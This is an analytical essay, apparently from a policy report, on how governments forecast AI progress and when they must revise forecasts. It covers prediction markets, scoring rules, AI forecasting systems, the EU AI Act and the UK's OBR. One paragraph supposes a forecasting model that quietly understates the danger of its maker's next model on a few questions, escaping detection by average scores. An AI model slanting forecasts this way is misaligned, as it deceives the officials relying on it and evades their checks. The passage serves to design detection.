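
Mandel's objection removes most of the support for the claim that crowds beat expert analysts. It weakens the case against forecasting in prose less, because a minister who reads a report also has to guess what "cannot rule out" means. Readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered. If one reader takes a forecast to mean 20% and another 70%, nobody can score it or tell whether a later report has revised it.

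The study also shows why the choice of score matters. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who knew nothing and answered 0% every time would have had an average distance of about 0.18, far better than the market. Stastny and Lehner found the same ranking with the Brier score, so their result did not depend on the improper measure. But the market was also badly calibrated, since only about a quarter of the events it put at around 70% happened. Events interesting enough to appear in an intelligence report are apparently less likely than they seem, and AI agencies should check their own warnings for this bias.

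### Why government platforms close

The American market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people but had almost no effect. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that an estimated 10 to 20 finished intelligence assessments had cited the market in its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council took charge of it for a while, then returned it to IARPA, whose job is research rather than daily operations. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

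The researchers asked 25 national security professionals how such a project could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. Sixty percent concerned bureaucratic incentives, 56% a lack of interest among decision-makers and 48% ignorance of how accurate the platforms were. Difficulty of use and distrust of an opaque method accounted for only 8% each. The interviewees all knew the platforms and many came through the researchers' contacts, so they are not a representative sample of the intelligence community.

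The remarks behind the 60% bear on whether scores can replace a market. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would dislike a system that recorded where they had been inaccurate. Unlike a manager in a firm, who cannot choose whether to receive the sales figures, staff in these agencies could avoid such a record by not using the platform, and no office was responsible for making them use it.

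Some of the officials' indifference was reasonable. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That is true of many decisions, but in the insurance example with costly preparation, a minister would wait at 20% and build the whole scheme at 40%. A platform would produce fewer unneeded forecasts if its staff asked policymakers where such thresholds lie before writing the questions.

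Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. A year later it had some 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, about 200 of whom took part regularly, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. They answered 30 to 40 live questions using only public information. Forecasters were anonymous and could vote for each other's comments, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. Anonymity may make forecasters less afraid of a damaging record, but it also means that no promotion depends on accuracy.

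In February 2023 the American public forecasting platform INFER announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their forecasters identical questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet (INFER, 2023). INFER had grown out of Foretell, a Georgetown University project, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. That year its forecasters answered questions on China's AI technology and on whether China could build advanced lithography tools, which print circuits onto chips. According to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024), the initiative's 50 selected "Pro" forecasters consistently beat the rest of the crowd.

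ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of the RAND study, reports that a Delphi group was slightly more accurate than the crowd on the lithography questions. One subject is not enough to rank the two methods, and the Delphi exercise's forecasts for 2030 cannot be scored yet.

In May 2025 RAND (2025) still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy. It has since closed, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative site is now a read-only archive that gives no reason for the closure. The position in 2026 is as follows:

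| Platform | Forecasters | Scale | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market (US) | Intelligence staff | 190,000 forecasts | Closed, funding ended in 2020 |
| Cosmic Bazaar (UK) | Officials from Britain and allied countries | 2,000 forecasters by 2023 | Unclear |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative and its predecessors (US) | Specialists and the public | 200,901 forecasts | Closed |

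Cosmic Bazaar may still operate out of public view, but the latest public sign of it seems to be the shared set of questions, which closed on 1 January 2024. Metaculus, a private company, continues to run public questions on AI. RAND still recommends the method. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that agencies should add probability forecasts to their existing techniques rather than replace those techniques.

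### Questions that resolve too late to teach anyone

When RAND's platform closed, it had scored 298 of its 409 questions. Organisers may have cancelled some of the other 111, but forecasters will never get feedback on any that were still open. Questions that take years to resolve also attract less effort. In summer 2026, a Metaculus question about the best score on an index of AI models at the end of August had 109 forecasters, while one about AI companies' guidelines at the end of 2034 had 18. The subjects differ, but forecasters who want feedback have good reason to choose the question that resolves sooner.

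A ministry can't wait until 2040 to learn whether its labour forecasters are any good, so it has to use short-run indicators. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a joint RAND and Metaculus method for finding them that resembles Scoblic and Tetlock's. A team breaks each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals that would reveal them, then turns the signals into forecast questions. If a question resolves unexpectedly, the team re-examines the scenarios.

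The method selects questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the long-run forecast. With the Brier score, this has a simple form. If P is the current long-run probability and Pᵢ is what it would become after answer i, which has probability wᵢ, then

expected improvement = Σ wᵢ (Pᵢ − P)²

Suppose the ministry gives a 20% chance that AI will have replaced a third of office workers by 2040. These two indicators, with invented numbers, both resolve next year:

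| | Chance of "yes" | 2040 probability after "yes" | After "no" | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms halve their junior hiring | 30% | 41% | 11% | 0.019 |
| A model passes a given benchmark score | 50% | 22% | 18% | 0.0004 |

The 20% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Answering the hiring question would lower that by about 12%, while answering the benchmark question would lower it by almost nothing. Organisers who choose questions for convenience will still tend to pick the less informative benchmark question, because it is easier to write and nobody will dispute the answer.

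The 41% and 11% estimates are the weak point, because next year's hiring figures will show who predicted hiring well, but not whether hiring is as informative about 2040 as those estimates imply. Skill at short-run forecasting may not carry over to long-run forecasting either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-run questions did not show whose long-run estimates to trust.

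Conditional questions address policy more directly. Forecasters might estimate the probability of a major AI-run cyberattack by 2030 if Britain licenses the most capable models, and the probability if it doesn't. Organisers cancel the question whose condition fails and score the other, so half of the forecasts can't be checked against an outcome.

There is also a subtler problem, because governments tend to act when they see danger. Suppose warning signs appear with a probability of 50%. Parliament passes the law 80% of the time if they appear and 20% of the time if they don't. The law reduces the chance of an attack in both cases:

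| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs appear | 30% | 40% |
| No warning signs | 5% | 10% |
| Correct conditional forecast | 25% | 16% |

Licensing mostly happens in the dangerous world, so the correct forecast given the law is higher, even though the law helps in every row. A minister who read the bottom line as the effect of the law would reject a useful measure. Adding the warning signs to the condition removes the distortion, but only if the question writer thinks of them, and each extra condition leaves more questions unscored.

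Some questions, such as how many lives a policy saved, will never have a usable outcome. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for these in 2021. Organisers ask two skilled groups the same question and reward each for predicting the other group's median answer. If members of one group expect the other to reason carefully, their best strategy is to reason carefully too. The researchers tested this on questions that did resolve, and people scored this way were about as accurate as those who received ordinary scores.

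The reciprocal score measures agreement, however, and two groups can agree because they share a mistake. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave 8.6%. If each group had been scored against the other's forecast, both would have received a reciprocal score of 0.004, where 0 is perfect. An AI did win gold, which gave the two forecasts Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. A participant who knew something the others didn't, perhaps from work inside an AI company, would have had a financial reason to leave that knowledge out of their forecast.

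### AI systems that forecast every day

People cannot often update their forecasts on many long-running questions. If reviewing one forecast takes 20 minutes, reviewing 100 daily would take 33 hours a day. An AI system can search the news and update all 100 each morning for little money, which helps when scores are averaged over every day a question is open.

The accuracy of these systems has risen quickly. The Guardian reported in 2025 that a system from the company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus contest to forecast 60 events that summer. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which gives people and language models the same questions. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute estimated by extending the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95%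 interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Developers have since released much stronger models than GPT-4.5, so any remaining gap is probably smaller than that. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares three AI systems' probabilities for political events with those of the Metaculus community and, for six events, with those of experts. Most of its value will come when enough of the events have resolved.

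Researchers can test a new AI forecasting system immediately on old questions, but its training data may contain the answers, or its web searches may find them. Questions about future events avoid this problem, but researchers must wait for the outcomes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes and resolves varied questions automatically, whereas earlier automated efforts drew on repetitive data such as weather and share prices. More questions make a score reliable sooner, but the score applies only to the version tested. If developers replace their models every few months, a ministry will often have only a short record for its current model and a longer one for a model it no longer uses.

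Copies of one AI forecaster are trained on the same text and make similar mistakes, so many runs of it are a poor substitute for a crowd. If the errors of separate runs have a correlation of 0.8, averaging a hundred runs removes only about 20% of the error variance. Errors from different companies' models are more independent, though these models are also trained on much the same internet text.

Forecasting AI is hard for these systems. They have been tested mainly on questions about elections, prices and conflicts, where past frequencies are a good guide. A model's training text ends before the newest AI systems appear, and it includes years of human forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Searching the web can fill in the recent developments, but it doesn't necessarily correct the bias from those forecasts.

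A government may also regulate the company that supplies its forecasting model. No public evidence shows that a developer has trained a model to give convenient forecasts about its own products, but an average score would be unlikely to reveal it. Suppose a system answers 995 of 1,000 questions honestly, but understates the danger by 30 percentage points on five questions about its maker's next model. Its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.00045, too little to notice. A ministry could score those five questions separately and compare the answers with those of human forecasters and rival companies' models. With only five outcomes, that comparison would reveal a problem much sooner than the scores would.

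## Rules that oblige a body to revise

A public body needs a revision rule, which is a commitment, in law or in its own procedures, that settles when it must reopen a forecast, scenario or assessment. Scores show forecasters how well they did, but they don't oblige anyone to publish a correction, so a ministry can have well-scored forecasts and still leave last year's estimate on its website. Four kinds of revision rule are relevant here.

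| Rule | What starts a revision | Who can block it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | A date | Whoever controls staff and money | AI changes faster than the calendar, or the new edition repeats the old one |
| Interim updates | The authors' judgement that something important has changed | The authors, by not writing one, and their funders | Updates stop when the authors are busy |
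| Trigger named in advance | An observation, such as a test result | Whoever decides whether the observation counts | Officials chose the wrong measure, or the measure stops working |
| Duty to publish errors | An outcome that differs from the forecast | The body itself, by forecasting vaguely | Staff explain the error and keep the assumption behind it |

### An annual report and its updates

The International AI Safety Report at first followed a fixed schedule. The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for it, and the first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025. The text was finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results for o3, a reasoning model that did far better than its predecessors on several hard tests. The main text therefore missed an important development, even though it was less than two months old at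 publication, and Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had to add a note about o3 at the front.

By the autumn the authors had decided that one report a year was too slow, and on 15 October 2025 they published a first "Key Update" to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Bengio explained in its foreword that significant changes can occur within months, sometimes weeks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl listed what had changed since January. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to 25%, and on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, from about 10% to 25%. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete in half of attempts had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. An official who relied on the January edition would therefore have underestimated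 that length by a factor of at least three.

The second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. It found that 12 companies had published safety frameworks in 2025, but that outsiders had difficulty verifying whether they followed them, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). The next full edition came out on 3 February 2026.

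These dates show a weakness of letting authors decide when to write updates. Readers waited 37 weeks for the first one and then received three documents in 16 weeks. The full edition's date depended as much on diplomacy as on science, since the International AI Safety Report (2026) announced that its findings would inform a summit in India later that month. A summit gives authors a firm deadline and an audience of ministers, but its date is not chosen to fit the release of new models.

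No Key Update seems to have appeared between February and the start of December 2026, although AI was developing at least as fast as in 2025. The authors may have judged that other publications met the need. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, presented a report on AI agents and loss of control in September. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes the July breach of Hugging Face as the report's particular focus. If the breach prompted the report, the panel responded within about ten weeks, which is fast for 40 experts from every region of the world. But the panel had already planned thematic briefs on fast-moving issues, and no published rule obliged it to react to an incident.

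*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts had full discretion over its content. The British government commissioned the report, and the secretariat that organises the work sits in the AI Security Institute, according to a statement from the International AI Safety Report. A government that disliked the findings could not edit them, but Britain could stop funding the secretariat.

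### How old the evidence is

Publication lag is the time between the last evidence a document uses and its publication. If a body publishes every T months with a lag of L months, its readers' newest evidence is L months old on the day of publication and L + T months old just before the next edition. On average it is

L + T/2

months old. An annual report with a three-month lag leaves readers with evidence that is nine months old on average and 15 months old at worst. With an update every four months and a lag of one month, those figures fall to three and five. The formula also shows that cutting the lag by two months helps the average reader as much as publishing four months more often. A faster review may be cheaper than an additional report.

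The main AI documents differ widely in their lags. The last two columns convert each lag into doublings of the length of task that AI systems can complete, at one doubling every four months and one every eight:

| Document | Latest evidence | Published | Lag in months | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | September 2026 | 21 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
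| British scenarios, first edition | October 2023 | April 2025 | 18 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| OECD trajectories | October 2025 | February 2026 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| British scenarios, new edition (task-length figure) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | December 2024 | January 2025 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| First Key Update (task-length figure) | August 2025 | October 2025 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
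| AI Security Institute's trends report (cyber estimate) | November 2025 | December 2025 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Over a lag of 21 months, tasks became about 38 times as long at the faster rate and six times as long at the slower one. These figures cover only the length of software and cyber tasks. The skill of robots or the number of firms that use AI may have changed much less. The figures also do not show how much, if at all, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey would have changed their answers.

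The lag of the first British scenarios would be only three months if it were counted to the cover date of January 2024. Every row gives the date of the newest evidence, but most of a document's evidence is older. The OECD's ratings, for example, described the systems of late 2024.

A report that is nearly current when published soon becomes outdated if the next edition is a year away. On 2 February 2026, an official who had read only the first full edition of the safety report was relying on evidence almost 14 months old, a period of about 3.5 doublings at the faster rate.

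### Signposts and triggers

A ministry that revises its forecast every January may not react to a surprise in March until the following January. Planners can avoid this delay by deciding in advance which observations would make them reopen the plan.

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army and published the method in 1993. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force them to change the plan substantially. They then identify which of these could plausibly fail within the life of the plan. For each vulnerable assumption, they define a signpost, an event or threshold that would show the assumption weakening or strengthening. They also choose shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

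The load-bearing assumption behind the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is that training computation tracks capability. A good signpost would be a model below the threshold that matches the best models of a year earlier on a named set of tests. As a shaping action, legislators could also count the computation a model uses when it answers, so that the total tracks capability more closely. The Act has no signpost, but it does have a hedge, since the Commission can classify an individual model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

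Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave extended the method in 2001 by attaching triggers to signposts. A trigger is a value of the signpost at which the planners have committed to act. If they choose a value that is reached sooner, they can act faster but risk more false alarms.

Suppose a cyber agency's plan assumes that task lengths double every eight months, while they really double every four. After t months, the real length exceeds the planned one by a factor of

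2^(t/4) / 2^(t/8) = 2^(t/8)

The agency tests six models a year. Each measurement is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), and the errors are independent.

| The agency reopens the plan when a result exceeds the planned length by a factor of | Typical delay if lengths double every four months | Chance of a false alarm within a year if the plan is right |
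|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.7 months | 54% |
| 2 | 8 months | 13% |

The lower trigger saves more than three months but sets off a needless review in about half of all years. That may be worthwhile if a review takes two analysts a fortnight, but it would not be if every alarm changed the law, because companies would have to follow rules based on noise. An agency could therefore use the lower trigger to reopen its forecast and the higher one to reopen its policy.

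Even a well-chosen trigger can fail if the measurement it depends on becomes unreliable. If a government had decided in 2025 to review its defences once METR measured an AI time horizon of 20 hours, the trigger would have become useless in May 2026, when METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The rule should therefore also require a review if the measurement is lost, since AI exceeding what a test can measure is itself a sign of rapid progress.

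Whoever decides whether a trigger has occurred can avoid the required revision by deciding that it has not. Suppose ministers had promised to review their cyber plans within 60 days if any model released in 2026 broke into the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range. Two models did, but a minister who did not want the review could have argued, with some plausibility, that they had not really solved the range because a router in it was misconfigured. Ministers could have reduced this risk by leaving the decision to the institute and agreeing beforehand that success on a faulty test counts unless staff repair the test and the models then fail it.

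The National Cyber Security Centre declared cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier out of date, in effect giving them all an expiry date after they were published. Authors could instead print an expiry date on the cover and list the results that would make the analysis expire sooner.

### What European law requires

The EU has a calendar, a power to revise and an alert system for its rules on general-purpose AI, but each applies to something different. Article 51 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, says the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission decides what is necessary, so this is weaker than the duty that "shall" suggests. The article also specifies no date or observation that would make an amendment necessary.

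Article 90 lets the scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then investigate the model but doesn't have to. An alert can therefore help correct the classification of a single model that the threshold misclassifies. Ten alerts about models just below the threshold would be strong evidence that the threshold was wrong, but no provision would oblige the Commission to draw that conclusion.

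Article 112, the review clause, requires the Commission to assess the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year, but the compute threshold is on neither list. The first dated review that clearly includes the threshold is the report on the whole Act, due by 2 August 2029, five years after the Act entered into force. Over five years, doubling every eight months would mean 7.5 doublings, and doubling every four months would mean 15. Neither trend is likely to last that long, but the comparison shows that a five-year review can do little to keep a number current when it depends on the state of the art.

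When the Commission does adopt a delegated act, the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states sit, can stop it by objecting within three months, and each can extend that period by three more. Not starting a revision blocks it more effectively than objecting to one, because Parliament and the Council have no draft to reject and no court or auditor receives a document in which the Commission explains its inaction.

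In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify the rules. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which requirements for high-risk systems it will limit where other product laws already give equal protection. It also allows the Commission to change a list of types of AI system in light of technical progress or new scientific evidence, but sets no deadline for doing so. Outsiders will know if the Commission misses the 2027 deadline, but if it never uses the power to change the list, they cannot tell whether it considered a change and rejected it or forgot.

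Under the Commission's Omnibus proposal, the duties for high-risk systems would have begun once the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, or by a set date at the latest. In the final text, legislators replaced this mechanism with fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delays are 16 months for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

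There is a good case for the change. A company can't plan around a date that depends on a future decision in Brussels, and the body that confirms readiness can postpone the law by not issuing a confirmation. But a fixed date may arrive before the standards are ready, and delayed standards were a main reason for postponing the duties.

Legislators could reduce this conflict by requiring a body to respond without dictating what it decides. Under the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, the government must respond to its independent advisers' yearly progress report, though it may disagree with them. A similar rule for the compute threshold would let the scientific panel declare the threshold out of date. The Commission would then have six months to propose a new one or publish its reasons for keeping the old one. Industry would still have time to comment, and the Commission would still decide whether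 to change the threshold.

### A committee with one deadline

The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its tasks include analysing the forecast trajectory of AI over several time horizons, assessing what adversaries may do with AI, and writing a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence.

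The committee must meet at least every three months until it ends on 31 December 2027. The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and make the unclassified part public. Few legislatures have asked such senior officials for a forecast of this kind. However, the section doesn't require probabilities, dated predictions or any update to the report in the 11 months between that deadline and the committee's end. If a model released in March 2027 contradicted the analysis, the committee could meet as required in June and leave the report unchanged.

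Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026) that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before the report is due. They worry that its members will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and put off the difficult disagreements. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public material showing whether the committee existed or had met, and none seems to have appeared since. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so the lack of public material is weak evidence that the committee hasn't formed or met.

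Other signs are hardly more informative. The Pentagon's chief AI officer is a member by law, but Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in May, covers targeting systems, computing centres and the speed of adoption without mentioning the committee. In March, Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Secretary about the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues add that he asked for a briefing within 60 days.

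The same act contains a better mechanism. A separate team must develop a framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, and the Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone, which makes delay harder to hide. But the milestones are slow. The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028, about two years after the act became law. Two years is long enough for three doublings if each takes eight months, or six if each takes four.

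A duty to revise also needs staff to carry it out. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A legislature that requires revisions without funding them may get a document that is on time but has had little work put into it.

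### A duty to publish errors

Under all the rules described so far, a body can replace an old forecast with a new one without comment. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts of the economy and the public finances, must also assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts. A 2011 law requires it to do this at least once in each financial year, and it does so in its forecast evaluation reports.

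In these reports the staff compare old forecasts with what happened and try to explain the difference. By law the OBR forecasts on the basis of current government policy, so it separates the effect of policies that ministers announced later from its own errors, which the forecasters need to learn from. It also separates out the effect of changes in how statisticians define or measure a quantity.

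An AI institute could divide its errors in a similar way. Suppose it forecast that models would complete two-hour cyber tasks by the end of 2027, and they completed six-hour tasks, three times as long. Staff rerun an old model and find that a change in the test accounts for a factor of 1.2. The institute had also assumed a fixed limit on the computation a model may use, and a higher limit accounts for a factor of 1.25. Dividing 3 by both leaves a factor of 2, which came from misjudging progress. Without this step, critics would blame the institute for the entire error, and its defenders could blame it all on the test.

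Publishing an error doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects its cause. From 2010 the OBR expected British productivity growth to recover towards its rate before the financial crisis, but for years growth fell short. Its staff described the shortfall in one evaluation after another but kept expecting a recovery. They did not announce until October 2017 that they would significantly reduce the assumption, and in November they cut it by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. This looks much like the revisions to solar power forecasts, except that those were upward.

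The reports were still useful. The OBR had kept the old forecasts next to the outcomes, so anyone could see how long the error had lasted, and the 2017 change first appeared in an evaluation report. Productivity growth is also hard to forecast from a few years of noisy data. But seven years is much too long to take to correct an assumption about AI, so an AI body would also need a rule about repeated errors. For example, the rule could require staff to change an assumption after three consecutive errors in the same direction, or explain publicly why they are keeping it. Three in a row is weak evidence of bias, as the arithmetic of revisions showed, but it is enough to justify asking for an explanation.

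No public AI body seems to have a comparable legal duty. Some come close in practice:

- The Government Office for Science published a table of changes to its scenarios, though an incomplete one.
- Japan's science ministry institute has checked which topics from its early surveys came true, but decades later.
- The AI Security Institute's chief executive admitted that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last longer.

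The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of the safety report, includes updates since the previous edition in every section. This helps readers who know the old text, but a list of changes in the field does not identify mistakes in the earlier edition. For example, "AI agents have become more reliable" does not show whether the authors had foreseen the improvement or were surprised by it.

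Private forecasters do more to grade their past predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its tournament and published results that were unflattering to its participants. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, writes that he and his colleagues make predictions every year and later grade them. Benaich is an investor, and the three past predictions he names in the announcement all came true, so a reader has to open the reports to find the failures. A statutory evaluation can't let its author choose which results to publicise.

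A body can also avoid having errors to publish by never making a checkable forecast. The OBR can't do this, because the same law obliges it to forecast at least twice in each financial year. If Parliament gave an AI institute only the evaluation duty, that might discourage it from forecasting at all. An institute with both duties could start by forecasting the answers to ten or twenty questions a year about its own tests, since it will learn those answers anyway.

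### Credibility, political pressure and closure

Officials have reasons to resist such rules, and not all of them are selfish. A body that changes its mind every few months may look as if it doesn't know what it is doing. Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn reported in 2020 that people in their experiments trusted a snow forecast less when it changed from one day to the next, but that an inaccurate forecast damaged trust more. Keeping a forecast that turns out wrong would therefore lose more trust than revising it. But the participants saw the outcome within a day or so, whereas a minister may never see the outcome of a forecast for 2035 and may have only the changes to judge it by.

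A body can make revising a forecast less embarrassing by publishing ranges. If it gives a range of four to 20 hours for next year's task length and then moves its central estimate from eight to 11, the earlier forecast need not look foolish. It can also revise on announced dates, so that a change looks routine rather than alarming.

Companies raise a stronger version of the objection, because a change in a legal threshold costs them money. But a regulator does not have to change its rules every time it revises a forecast. It could update its forecast every quarter and its thresholds once a year, with notice. In between, companies could use the forecast to see where the thresholds were likely to move.

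More frequent revision also gives ministers more occasions to interfere. A department that wants to attract investment might ask for an optimistic update before a trade visit. Interim updates are the most vulnerable, because somebody has to decide whether and when to write them, and a request for a two-week delay leaves no trace. A calendar protects staff better because a missed date is public. Triggers also protect them if the observation that sets off a revision comes from outside the department. None of these rules prevents pressure on the content. To resist that, staff need secure posts and the right to publish without approval.

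A government that can't change a forecast may still close the body that produces it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, and gave it a board with equal numbers from both parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut spending ended its funding. Critics had complained that its studies came too late for the legislative timetable and duplicated work done elsewhere. Congress never repealed the law that established the office, so for decades it had a statutory mandate but no staff. The Government Accountability Office took up part of the work and set up a dedicated technology team in 2019.

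The Strategic Futures Group, part of the National Intelligence Council, wrote *Global Trends*, a public study of the next two decades that American intelligence had issued about every four years since 1997. In August 2025, when the next edition was due, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it would close the group. The office accused the group of breaking professional standards in its draft to promote a political agenda. It did not publish the draft with the accusation, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the group had been biased or had merely reached unwelcome conclusions.

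Neither closure followed from a published list of errors, and the OBR has survived more than a decade of publishing its own. Three cases are too few to show that publishing errors is safe. But together with the end of two American forecasting platforms, they suggest that a body should plan for its own closure. It can deposit its forecasts, with their exact wording and resolution rules, in an archive that another institution controls. The Office of Technology Assessment's reports are still online, so anyone can compare them with what happened, but nobody outside government can do this with the 190,000 forecasts that intelligence staff made on a classified network.
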